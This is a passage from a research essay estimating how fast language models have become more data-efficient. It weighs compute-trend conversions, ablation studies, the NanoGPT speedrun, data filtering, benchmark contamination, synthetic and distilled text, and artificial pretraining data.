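Some of the improvement may also have little to do with learning from text. Newer models can look further back when they predict a token, which makes the token easier to guess. Ho and colleagues estimate that the yearly drop in loss from longer contexts was 10% to 60% as large as the drop from all algorithmic progress. Switching from whole words to word fragments can also lower the measured loss substantially without any change in the model's design. And the fit doesn't separate better text from better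 learning, so we couldn't work out how much learning had improved even from a precise figure for tokens.

### Converting computation into tokens

Since the token estimate is so uncertain, we could instead convert the firmer compute trend into tokens. A compute multiplier of 4 means the product of parameters and tokens has fallen to a quarter. If the new method makes each token four times as useful, a lab can train a model of the same size on a quarter of the text. If it makes tokens and parameters each twice as useful, the lab needs half as much text. If it only makes parameters more useful, the lab can use a smaller model but needs just as much text.

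A compute multiplier of m gives a data multiplier of m^s, where s is the share of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, that goes to tokens. If we know only that a method acts like having m times as much compute, a natural guess is that the gain splits evenly between parameters and tokens, so s is one half and the data multiplier is √m. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, a lab with m times the compute would use √m times as many parameters and √m times as many tokens, so a lab that needs 1/m as much compute would cut both by a factor of √m.

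With an even split, the 2.7-fold yearly saving in computation becomes a 1.6-fold yearly saving in tokens. The interval of 5 to 14 months becomes a yearly saving in tokens of between 1.35-fold and 2.3-fold.

But s can even be negative, because a method can save computation by using more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that labs had been making models too large for their data. Ho and colleagues estimate that correcting this cut the computation needed by a factor of 4 for a model on the scale of Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and 1.44 training tokens per parameter. With a quarter of PaLM's computation and 20 tokens per parameter, a lab would train a model with about 73 billion parameters on 1.45 trillion tokens, compared with PaLM's 780 billion tokens.

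| What the method changes | Compute multiplier | Data multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Each token is worth 4 times as much | 4 | 4 |
| Tokens and parameters are each worth twice as much | 4 | 2 |
| Each parameter is worth 4 times as much | 4 | 1 |
| Better balance of parameters and tokens, at PaLM's scale | 4 | 0.54 |

Image recognition methods have saved a lot of computation without shrinking the dataset. Between 2012 and 2019, researchers cut the computation needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier, by a factor of 44. OpenAI, which tracked this progress, counted only systems trained on the same ImageNet photographs as AlexNet and no other data. Erdil and Besiroglu's 2022 study of image recognition, which Ho and colleagues used as a model for their own, also found that most algorithmic progress saved computation rather than data. That suggests an s below one half for images, compared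 with 0.94 in the main fit for language.

Other improvements save time or money without changing either quantity. FlashAttention, a faster way to do the transformer's main calculation, moves less data inside the chip, but the model still does the same arithmetic on the same tokens.

### Where the compute gains came from

Ho and colleagues extended their trend from 2014 to 2023 and estimated a total saving of about 22,000-fold, though they never saw a gain that large in their data. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find this saving by experiment. They replaced the components of a small modern transformer with older ones and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same loss.

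Most components gave a gain of less than a factor of 2. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the switch from the older LSTM design, predicted a total gain of 21.7 times, but making all the changes at once gave only 7.9. Published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better datasets and better ways of splitting text into tokens raise the total to about 76, which still leaves a factor of 290 unexplained. Because the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains, projections that assume gains multiply may be too high.

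This is partly because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate it to 352-fold at the scale of 2023 training runs. A better balance of parameters and tokens contributes another factor of 3.7 at that scale, and everything else contributes 2.6. These gains multiply to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. The transformer and the better balance account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, but the better balance increased the need for text.

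The figure of 352 is extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of computation, according to Epoch AI. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and a slightly different slope for the LSTM would change the total a lot. But the experiments do show that the advantage grows, and this alone makes a yearly rate hard to interpret.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the rate of progress depends on the reference model. Suppose labs had switched to transformers with mixture-of-experts layers and then only trained bigger ones every year. Their methods would appear to improve by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but would show a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer.

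A projection that starts from today's models should measure gains against a modern transformer with a sensible balance of parameters and tokens. Only the last factor of 2.6 in the 3,360-fold gain improves on that reference. If all of that improvement came between 2017 and 2023, efficiency grew by 17% a year in computation, or 8% a year in tokens if the gain is split evenly between parameters and tokens.

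Byrnes reaches a similar view in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), which sorts the gains into five groups. Apart from the transformer itself, changes to the core learning algorithm have cut the computation needed by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. Techniques for handling longer contexts are important, but Byrnes can't quantify their effect. Better use of hardware saves a lot of money, but the savings are limited because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time. Better data is the fourth group. The fifth covers changes such as reinforcement learning and image handling, which give models new abilities that a single efficiency figure doesn't capture.

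Only the 30% a year is clearly about learning, and an even split turns it into 14% a year in tokens. Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, and much of his estimate rests on work by Gundlach and colleagues. As a rough check, he notes that OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, and that by early 2026 the nanochat recipe could match GPT-2 for $73. He splits this 600-fold drop in cost into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for better use of the hardware and 8 for better data. The split is a guess, but it shows how a large fall in cost could include only a modest improvement in learning.

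Byrnes also suspects that Amodei's figure of a fourfold gain each year counts some progress twice. If a company buys more chips, the share of time the chips spend on useful work might drop from 60% to 40%, and engineers might then bring it back to 60%. The company could call this a 1.5-fold gain from better methods, but an outsider would see only a company with more chips, and the change doesn't reduce the amount of text needed for training.

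### How uncertain the compute trend is

Epoch AI's 2026 review of published estimates found error bars running from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. One common method is to pick a fixed level of ability and plot how the least computation used to reach it has changed over time. So few models are at any one level that this method sometimes gives absurd results, such as a 30,000-fold gain in a year.

Anson Ho, who wrote the review, also criticizes the statistical fit that he and his colleagues published in 2024. The fit assumes that every lab has equally good methods. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimate much too high or too low, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. If he means the exponential growth rate, the yearly gain would fall from 2.7-fold to about 1.1-fold.

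Ho's best guess is nevertheless a tenfold gain each year, with an 80% chance that it is between 2-fold and 50-fold, though he says his guess might be different on another day. With an even split, the gain for tokens is 3.2-fold a year, with a range of 1.4 to 7. But the guess covers post-training as well as pretraining, and he thinks much of the gain comes from better data, including text written by other models. It is therefore too high as an estimate of how much better models have become at learning from the same text.

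### Tokens saved in direct comparisons

A cleaner approach is to train two models on the same text and see which reaches a given level of performance first. Allen-Zhu (2025) did this in *Physics of Language Models* for Canon layers, an addition to the transformer that increases its parameter count by less than 0.2%. An ordinary transformer moves information between tokens only through attention, which searches the whole preceding text. A Canon layer also passes each token a weighted mix of its own signal and those of the three tokens before it.

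Allen-Zhu trained models with and without Canon layers on a trillion tokens and tracked their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. He then found the point at which the model with the layers first reached the other model's final score.

| Model size | Training tokens | Tokens saved | Data multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters | 1 trillion | 25% | 1.33 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 2 trillion | 37% | 1.59 |
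| 3 billion parameters | 1 trillion | 32% | 1.47 |
| 8 billion parameters | 1 trillion | 28% | 1.39 |

The square-root rule doesn't apply here because the two models are practically the same size, so any saving has to come from the text. The exact percentages are uncertain, since MMLU scores jump by two or three points between checkpoints. The direction is much clearer, because the models with Canon layers had better average scores on 13 benchmarks in all eight matched pairs.

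This is one of the best-documented savings at a realistic scale, but it is only a factor of 1.4. Reaching 2.5-fold a year would take nearly three independent discoveries of this size a year. In earlier experiments with 100 billion tokens, the benefit was mostly too small to distinguish from random variation. Small experiments can therefore hide a method's benefit, and they can also exaggerate it. When Allen-Zhu added Canon layers to gated linear attention, an alternative to the transformer's attention that needs less computation, the saving was 62% at 1.3 billion parameters but only 24% at 8 billion. He also cites a study of new optimizers, the rules that adjust parameters during training, by Wen and colleagues. Developers had reported savings of 29% to 50%, but the best of these optimizers saved at most 9% against a well-tuned baseline.

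The NanoGPT speedrun gives a longer record. Contestants try to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight chips. They started from Andrej Karpathy's 2024 copy of the smallest GPT-2, which needed 10 billion tokens and 45 minutes. By September 2024 the record holders needed 5 billion tokens, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, an index entry for the project. The project's own page, *Modded-NanoGPT*, later listed 0.73 billion tokens and 2 minutes 20 seconds, a time contestants reached around October 2025.

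The data multiplier is 13.7, which accounts for most of the 19-fold gain in speed. Over the year and a half since Karpathy's version, that is almost sixfold a year. But his version copied GPT-2, a model from 2019, and much of the early progress came from adding improvements that researchers had already made since then, such as a better way to represent word order. Over the six and a half years since GPT-2, a 13.7-fold gain is about 1.5-fold a year, which seems a fairer measure of how quickly people find new methods.

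The pace has also been uneven. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025 before falling again. Wang (2026) reported a new record of 77 seconds in June 2026 but gave no token count. A separate track counts training steps and allows changes only to the optimizer and a few settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that AI agents made about 10,000 training runs on this track in two weeks and lowered the record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930.

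Outside language, progress in learning from less experience has sometimes been faster. A 2021 study by Dorner, which Ho and colleagues cite, tracked systems that learn Atari games and simulated movement by trial and error. The experience needed to reach a fixed score halved every 5 to 18 months, so it fell by a factor of 1.6 to 5.3 per year. This trend measures data directly and needs no conversion. But researchers in that field were deliberately trying to reduce the amount of play, and a game score is a much narrower target than general skill with language.

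### Whether past rates are a guide

Past gains in data efficiency may have been slow because labs had little reason to train on less text. In OpenAI's 2025 discussion of GPT-4.5, where Selsam put the data gap at 100,000-fold, the panel said that deep learning had been about compute efficiency "for decades", according to notes by Deciphr AI. The panel expected small gains in data efficiency to add up, but these were just beginning. Weights & Biases also reported from the discussion that the field had not yet mobilized around data efficiency as it had around computation.

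If the panel is right, a trend fitted to the years up to 2023 mostly measures the data that labs happened to save while trying to save computation. A serious effort to save data could make faster progress. Four gains of 20% would halve the data requirement, and large labs might well find four a year.

However, many of the early models in Ho and colleagues' collection learned only from the small training set that came with each benchmark. Their developers couldn't add more text, so they had a strong reason to get as much as possible from what they had. The Slowrun contest also suggests that neglected ideas can produce a quick burst of progress without a lasting increase in the rate. Labs will probably make some rapid gains as they turn to data efficiency, but a forecast shouldn't assume that the first year's pace will continue.

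### The yearly data multiplier

The estimates for language models fall into this range. "Even split" means the square root of a compute multiplier.

| Evidence | Basis | Yearly data multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, learning algorithms since 2018 | Even split | 1.1 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, all gains from 2012 to 2023 | Even split | 1.4 |
| NanoGPT records, counted from GPT-2 in 2019 | Tokens | 1.5 |
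| Ho and colleagues, compute trend | Even split | 1.6 (1.35 to 2.3) |
| Ho and colleagues, token trend | Tokens | 2.5 (0.95 to 7.4) |
| Epoch AI, best guess with post-training | Even split | 3.2 (1.4 to 7) |
| NanoGPT records, counted from 2024 | Tokens | about 6 |

The sixfold figure mostly reflects an outdated starting point, and the two estimates above it include gains from better data. The lowest estimate, 1.1, excludes the gain from the transformer, which is reasonable only if no comparable advance happens again. A multiplier of about 1.5 a year is a sensible middle value, with 1.1 and 3 as the limits. The data requirement would then halve about every 20 months, with a range of about 8 months to 7 years.

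## How much of the trend is better data rather than better learning?

Between 2019 and 2025, better training text saved more computation than better model recipes did, at least in small training runs. This makes the yearly data multiplier of about 1.5 harder to interpret, because a model trained on well-chosen text needs fewer tokens even if its learning algorithm is no better. If two identical models each trained on a billion tokens, one on textbooks and the other on adverts and cookie notices, the first would answer more science questions correctly. That difference would count as progress in data efficiency on a trend line, even though both models used the same learning algorithm.

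Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data, though he bases the claim on experience rather than detailed evidence. In the Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho gives a reason to take it seriously. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, would differ in efficiency by a factor of about a million, but their designs look too similar to explain a gap that large.

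### From web pages to training text

Most training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) tested the steps that turn these pages into a training corpus. It kept the training recipe fixed and changed only the text, so differences in score came from the data. Its main score is an average over 22 tests, scaled so that guessing gets 0 and perfect answers get 100.

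The first step, extraction, pulls the readable text out of a page's code. Models trained on Common Crawl's own extracted text scored 20.7, and a better extraction tool raised this to 24.1. Simple rules then remove spam and repetitive pages, and deduplication removes copies. Models trained on data from two different deduplication methods scored within 0.2 points of each other.

A quality classifier then ranks the remaining pages. The best one was a very simple program trained to distinguish random web pages from two kinds of good text: answers to instructions, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain language. Keeping only the top-ranked pages raised the score of models with 1.4 billion parameters from 27.5 to 30.2. The choice of examples mattered a lot. Models with 7 billion parameters scored 41.0 with this classifier, but only 35.7 with one that used Wikipedia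 as its example of good text.

The last step is mixing in other sources, such as Wikipedia, books and code. This raised the scores of the weaker web corpora by one or two points but lowered the score of the best-filtered one from 31.1 to 29.9.

The whole pipeline cut 240 trillion tokens to 3.8 trillion. An ordinary transformer with 7 billion parameters scored 64% on MMLU after training on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from this set. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 66% after training on 15 trillion. At face value, better data cut the tokens needed for a similar score almost sixfold, without a new learning method.

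### One recipe and one corpus for each year

In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel's website published an experiment that separates the effect of better data from that of better learning. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers took one published model recipe and one public corpus. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and differ in features such as the optimizer, how the model represents word order and its initial parameter values. The corpora run from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb draws on a far larger part of the web and uses much more sophisticated filtering.

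The researchers trained models on combinations of these at five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations, and looked for the best split between parameters and tokens at each one. The largest budget is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. Because some text is easier to predict, they couldn't compare losses across corpora, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

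| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Compute multiplier | Per year, with one standard deviation either side |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 12.0 | 1.51 (1.45 to 1.57) |
| Model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 (1.19 to 1.29) |
| Both | about 15 | 1.57 (1.49 to 1.65) |

Multiplying the separate gains would give a total gain of 44 times, or 1.88 times a year. The researchers measured the joint gain directly by comparing the 2019 recipe on 2019 text with the 2025 recipe on 2025 text, and got a total gain about a third as large.

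This shortfall seems odd because they also found that the two kinds of improvement hardly interact. Adding a model effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores at one of the budgets. But gains that add up in score multiply in computation only if the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of computation, at the same slope for every combination of model and data. A 44-fold gain would mean matching the 2019 result with a model of about 44 million parameters. The main reasons for the shortfall are probably that models that small may score close to guessing on some of the tests and that several newer design changes help only at larger scales.

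The split between data and models therefore depends on whether we count the new text or the new recipe first. If both separate gains start from the 2019 setup, counting the text first gives it a factor of 12 and leaves a factor of 1.25 for the recipe. Counting the recipe first gives it a factor of 3.7 and leaves about 4 for the text. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for between half and nine tenths of the joint gain.

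Neither datasets nor training recipes improved steadily. The Pile, a corpus that combines 22 sources including medical papers, patents, legal opinions and parliamentary proceedings, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Its developers had aimed for variety, and patents probably don't help a small model much with everyday multiple-choice questions. A test of legal or scientific knowledge might have favored the Pile. The researchers also expect the Pile to do better at larger scales, where OpenWebText would be too small. The GPT-NeoX recipe scored below GPT-2 at the largest budget, even though it was better at predicting a common set of educational text.

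The gain from models is less certain than the gain from data. The researchers could tune each recipe only roughly, and they think the true uncertainty is larger than their error bars. All the models used the same tokenizer and context length, so the estimate excludes improvements in those. It also excludes changes that keep very large training runs stable, which the researchers consider the main contribution of model research in this period. The datasets they tested were mostly different selections from the web, and didn't include text written by hired experts or by other models.

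### Text that resembles the test

A filter can raise scores on a narrow set of ten easy benchmarks partly by selecting text that resembles the questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) does this deliberately with a method called benchmark-targeted ranking, which scores web documents by their similarity to practice questions from ten common benchmarks and keeps the closest matches. Compared with no filter, this gave a compute multiplier of 4.7 on the average of those benchmarks. The size of a gain from better data depends on the test used to measure it. Here the multiplier was 10.4 on ARC-Easy but only 1.8 on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

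The advantage didn't carry over to other tests. These scores are for models with 7 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Filter | The ten benchmarks | 39 other tests |
|---|---|---|
| DataComp-LM's classifier | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| Matched to the ten benchmarks | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Matched to the 39 other tests | 65.0 | 46.4 |

Ordinary quality filters have a milder form of the same problem, because researchers choose them by checking benchmark scores. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained models on text that a classifier had filtered more and more strictly. Scores on ARC-Easy generally rose, but the models often got worse at predicting the high-quality text that the classifier had used as its example. They suggest that the classifier favours documents unlike ordinary web pages, which removes noise but also happens to select text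 closer to benchmark questions.

Someone who measured loss on the high-quality text could have concluded that strict filtering did harm. Ho and colleagues measured their long-run trend by loss on fixed test texts, so data may not have contributed the same share to that trend as it did to these benchmark scores.

A filter can also let in test questions. *Gaperon* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers hid 35 questions from three benchmarks, with their answers, among 99,965 web documents. DataComp-LM's classifier ranked every question from two of the benchmarks in the top 5%. If copies of those questions are already on the web, a filter that keeps only the top 5% makes them about 20 times as common in the training text. The researchers also found exact matches for 24% of MMLU's questions in the training text of OLMo 2, compared with 1% for its predecessor.

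However, leaked questions don't seem to explain the DataComp-LM results. When Li and colleagues removed the overlaps with MMLU that they could detect and retrained the model, its score went from 51.8% to 52.7%. Leakage may be worse in newer models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that 85% of the test questions in OpenBookQA, a science benchmark, had leaked into the training data of ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base.

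### Whether discarded text counts

Suppose a lab collects 10 trillion tokens, a filter keeps the best 1 trillion, and a model trained on those does as well as the same model trained on all 10 trillion. The data multiplier is 10 if the data budget counts only the text the model trained on, because that fell from 10 trillion tokens to 1 trillion. It is 1 if the budget counts all the text the lab collected, which is still 10 trillion tokens.

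In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) trained models for either one pass over a large web corpus or ten passes over the best tenth of it, so both processed the same number of tokens. The filtered tenth gave better scores, provided that they raised the weight decay to limit overfitting. Their largest model did better with about 25 billion different tokens than with 252 billion.

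Counting only the kept text matches how we count for people. A person's 200 million tokens include what they heard and read, but not the manuscripts a publisher rejected or the textbooks a school decided against. The count also leaves out the work of selecting and ordering that data, as when parents simplify their speech for toddlers, teachers put arithmetic before algebra, and readers give up on books that bore them. If we count rejected web pages as part of a model's data, we should also count the selection done for a child.

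Finding good training text is also a hard skill. Li and colleagues found that human judgments of quality were of limited use for choosing it. In the benchmark-targeting experiments, selecting web pages that resembled computer code from GitHub did worse than using no filter, while selecting pages that resembled school maths problems did nearly as well as the best method. A system that could choose its own training text this well would be a better learner in the ordinary sense. But in these pipelines, people and a separate classifier choose the text before training begins.

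Counting all 10 trillion tokens makes more sense when text is scarce. A filter that has to search 10 trillion tokens to find 1 trillion good ones doesn't help in a language or specialist field that has only 1 trillion in total. If we count every token searched, filtering saves no data, only the computation of training on the rejected tokens.

It makes sense for a projection to count only the text kept after filtering, because the published corpus sizes behind the data gap are also totals after filtering. But we should record the gain from selection separately from the gain in learning. We should also count the same way throughout, because the size of the gap depends on which text is counted. DataComp-LM's 3.8 trillion filtered tokens are 19,000 times as many as a person who has taken in 200 million, while the 240 trillion it started from are 1.2 million times as many.

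### Filtering for larger models

A strict filter leaves less text, so a long training run has to repeat it. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, studied this with models that learn from captioned images. They started with 128 million image-caption pairs and modelled the error after n samples as

error = a × n^b + d

The exponent b measures how useful the data is. It was −0.18 for the best tenth of the pairs and −0.10 for the fourth-best tenth. In the paper's model, b moves towards zero each time the network sees the same pairs again. After about four passes, another pass over the best tenth helped less than a first pass over the fourth-best. Training on the tenth of the data kept by one popular filter was 7.5 percentage points ahead of training on the unfiltered set after 128 million samples, but behind it after 450 million.

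Larger language models also tolerate bad text better. In the benchmark-targeting experiments, which didn't repeat any text, the best share to keep rose from 3% at 10²⁰ operations to 30% at 10²³. The fitted formula is

percentage kept = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

where C is the number of operations. Extended further, it reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it, making as many passes as helped. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions than on the raw text. Models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the raw text, given enough passes. Models also benefited from extra documents whose words were in random order, perhaps because "France" and "Paris" still appeared together. But the strictest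 filter left only 2.1% of the text, or 14 million tokens, so the raw text had a big advantage in quantity.

Mohri and colleagues predict that raw text would beat a standard filter on the full 240 trillion tokens at around 10³⁰ operations, 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far. The figure from the benchmark-targeting experiments, 4 × 10²⁵, is far lower, probably in part because those experiments began with text that others had already cleaned and deduplicated. Both figures are long extrapolations. Removing spam will probably remain worthwhile for years, but ranking decent documents by quality matters less as models grow.

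Fang and colleagues are more optimistic about strict filters, since theirs still beat the looser one after ten passes. They accept that the looser filter would probably win if text were much scarcer than computation, a situation labs seem to be approaching.

All this suggests that the factor of 12 for data would be smaller at the frontier, where training runs use about 50 million times as much computation as the largest run in the experiment. But the transformer's advantage over older designs grows with scale. Data's threefold lead over models may therefore not hold for the largest systems.

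### The limit of selection

Selecting from a fixed stock can't keep producing gains, because a filter can't find better text than the stock contains. Returns already show signs of diminishing. Fang and colleagues selected the best 138 billion of DataComp-LM's 3.8 trillion tokens, less than 4%. Training on these gave an average score of 46.1, compared with 44.4 for a random sample of the same size, although the MMLU score rose by nearly four points. *From Data to Device* (2026) reports that raising the threshold for educational quality helped German models trained on 20 billion tokens each, but only up to a point.

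Reducing the data to a person's 200 million tokens by selection alone would mean keeping one token in 19,000 from a set that is already the best 1.6% of the web text collected. Nobody has shown that such a small selection could replace the rest.

A projection that runs for decades should therefore rely mainly on gains in learning. In the experiment, better model recipes reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.24 a year. The equivalent factor for tokens is 1.11 if the savings are split evenly between parameters and tokens, or 1.24 if they all come from tokens. The NanoGPT speedrun, in which everyone trains on the same web text, gave a factor of about 1.5 a year counting from GPT-2, but only for one small model and one target loss. About 1.2 a year is a reasonable estimate for learning alone. At that rate, the data requirement halves in just under four years, rather than the 20 months it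 would take at 1.5.

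## Should synthetic, rephrased and distilled text count as training data?

Whether to count model-written text as training data depends on where its information came from and what the count is for. Suppose a new model trains on 200 million human-written tokens, about as many as a person takes in by adulthood, and on billions more that an older model produced by rephrasing them. The new model has used about as much data as a person if we count only the 200 million tokens, but about 75,000 times as much if we add the 15 trillion tokens that the older model learned from.

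Labs now produce this kind of text, known as synthetic data, in bulk. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes FinePhrase, a set of rewritten web pages totaling 486 billion tokens, over 2,000 times what a person takes in.

### Rewriting human text

In rephrasing, one model is prompted to rewrite a web page, for example as a Wikipedia article or a series of questions and answers, and another model trains on the result. Maini and colleagues introduced an influential version, WRAP, in 2024.

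In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models to find out when synthetic text helps. They had a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite unfiltered web pages and write new textbook chapters on topics taken from such pages. At least in the larger runs, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than web text, and textbooks alone gave notably higher losses.

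Some of this gain probably comes from cleaner text, because rewriting a messy page as clear prose has some of the same effect as filtering for quality. Rewrites by the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 were better training text than those by the 3-billion-parameter version, but rewrites by the 70-billion-parameter version were no better than the 8-billion version's and sometimes worse. If the models trained on these rewrites were mainly learning the rewriter's extra knowledge, the largest rewriter should have helped most.

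The gain from synthetic text is easier to interpret when the amount of human text is fixed. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens of web text. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 rewrote each of the 164,000 documents 32 times, which produced about 3.7 billion extra tokens. Mixing in the rewrites lowered the loss from 3.55 to 3.41, a data multiplier of 1.48, and further rewrites would probably add little. Joining all the versions of a document into one long document raised the multiplier to 1.64. The best method inserted short explanations of how each part of a document leads to the next, and reached 1.80.

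These multipliers count only the human text. The baseline would need 296 million tokens to match the simple rewrites, but Llama 3.1 had trained on 15 trillion. If we include those tokens, the new method used about 50,000 times more data than the baseline, instead of 1.48 times less.

Counting all 15 trillion tokens seems too strict, because most of what Llama knows never gets into its rewrites. Kim and colleagues also argue that the new model isn't just absorbing a stronger model's knowledge. When they made the new model five times larger, the rewrites lowered its loss by more, even though a stronger model should have less to learn from the same teacher. They cite an experiment in which Llama 3.1 got better at a factual task by training on its own rewrites. They are less confident about the inserted explanations, which give a knowledgeable model more room to add information of its own.

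Kang and colleagues found that large models tolerated a high share of synthetic text less well than small ones did. This may be compatible with Kim's result, because the alternative to synthetic text was fresh web text in Kang's study and more repetition of the same 200 million tokens in Kim's.

### Expanding a corpus without a teacher

A model trained only on a given corpus can't add facts about the world that the corpus doesn't contain, but it can make the facts it does contain easier to learn. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mentions a well-known weakness of language models: after training on "A is B", a model may fail to infer that B is A. A sentence stating the reverse would tell most people nothing new, but the model can learn from it.

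They first find pairs of related documents in the corpus, such as a research paper and the code that implements it. They train a model to write one document of a pair when given the other, then have it write new documents based on documents drawn at random from the whole corpus. Given a forum post about coffeehouses in San Diego, the model wrote an essay about espresso machines and beans. Finally, they train a model on the original and synthetic text together.

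They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter model and 10 billion tokens of human text. Every run processed 200 billion tokens in total.

| Training text | Average score on question-answering tests |
|---|---|
| 10 billion human tokens, 20 passes | 47.7 |
| 10 billion human tokens, 12.5 passes, plus 75 billion synthetic tokens | 50.0 |
| 200 billion human tokens, one pass | 53.2 |

The synthetic text gave 42% of the improvement from 20 times as much human text. In a larger experiment with 50 billion human tokens, it gave just under half, and Knoche puts the best result at roughly 60%.

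Benchmark scores tend to rise with the logarithm of the amount of data. If they do here, 42% of the improvement would take far less than 42% of the extra text, and the synthetic text was worth having 20^0.42, or about 3.5, times as much human text. The larger experiment gives a lower factor, about 3, because its comparison model had only 482 billion different tokens, less than ten times the 50 billion.

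Even these factors may be too high. Yang and colleagues used the same training settings for every run, and a model that makes 20 passes over its text may need much stronger weight decay to perform best. They also used an outside model to find the related documents, although it wrote none of the training text. In the smaller experiment, 15% of the synthetic documents contained factual errors, compared with about 2% of real ones. With 50 billion tokens to learn from, the error rate for synthetic documents fell to 9%.

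This is still close to a real gain in data efficiency, because almost everything the final model learned came from the original corpus, and the extra resource used was computation.

### Imitating a stronger model

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher, often by matching the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, as q0's snapshots did.

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students and teachers with up to 12.6 billion parameters. When tokens were limited, students reached a lower loss than models of the same size trained without a teacher. With enough tokens, training without a teacher caught up and usually overtook distillation. Improving the teacher helped only up to a point, after which the student's loss rose because it could no longer match the teacher's predictions closely enough.

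Distillation also lost its advantage when Busbridge and colleagues counted the computation used to train the teacher. A lab that wants one model and has no teacher should therefore train that model directly.

The same problem arises with data. In these experiments, the teacher and student trained on different parts of a web corpus, so the student benefited from text it never read. Counting only the student's tokens overstates its data efficiency, because much of the learning had already happened in the teacher.

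Patel suspects that this kind of copying is common in the industry. Competitors can collect a closed model's answers through its public interface, but they can't see its training methods. He thinks this is why openly available models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. If he is right, a new model that matches last year's best with less text may have done so because it trained on that model's answers, not because it has a better learning method.

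### Learning from successful attempts

Patel describes reinforcement learning as another way to generate training data, because the model learns from its own successful attempts. This works only if the model already succeeds occasionally, which is one reason labs also pay experts to write worked examples.

A checker that marks each attempt right or wrong adds at most one bit of information per attempt, so most of the text in the attempts isn't new information. A thousand attempts of 1,000 tokens each add up to a million tokens of text, but the verdicts contain at most 1,000 bits, which is equivalent to 250 tokens at 4 bits per token.

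AlphaStar, which reached the Grandmaster league in the strategy game StarCraft II, looks far less data-efficient if its games against itself count as training data. It began by imitating 971,000 human games, or about 18 years of play. Knoche estimates that it then played against versions of itself for the equivalent of 13,300 years. A person can become competitive at the game in less than a year. AlphaStar therefore needed at least 18 times as much experience as a person if we count only the human games, and more than 13,000 times as much if we count all its practice.

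### Artificial sequences

Some useful training data contains no language. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) generated such data from a 12-by-12 grid of cells, each in one of ten states. At every step, a rule sets each cell's new state based on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. The rule is a small random neural network, different for each sequence. They discarded sequences that were too simple, then trained models to predict how the grids would change. To do this well, a model has to work out the rule from earlier steps.

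The models then trained on ordinary text. After a warm-up on 164 million grid tokens, a model with 3 billion parameters learned up to 1.6 times faster. With about 61 billion tokens of text, it could match the final result of an ordinary run on 98 billion.

The grids also worked better than a warm-up on 1.6 billion tokens of educational web text. All the models in that comparison went on to train on about 9 billion tokens of web text, so a little more text at the start probably taught them little that was new, while the grids gave practice at something different. The result therefore doesn't show that one grid token is worth ten tokens of text.

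Earlier work had reported savings of 33% from warm-ups on another artificial language, made of nested brackets. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, found that such savings were unreliable. They ran their smallest models three times in each of 48 set-ups, which varied the human language, the type of brackets and the way text was split into tokens. The warm-up helped in all three runs in 20 set-ups, hurt in all three in 6, and had mixed results in the other 22. English did best, with consistent gains in seven of its eight set-ups. Lee and colleagues' result looks more solid because they also repeated their runs and found that the grids helped at every model size, but they tested only on English text and computer code.

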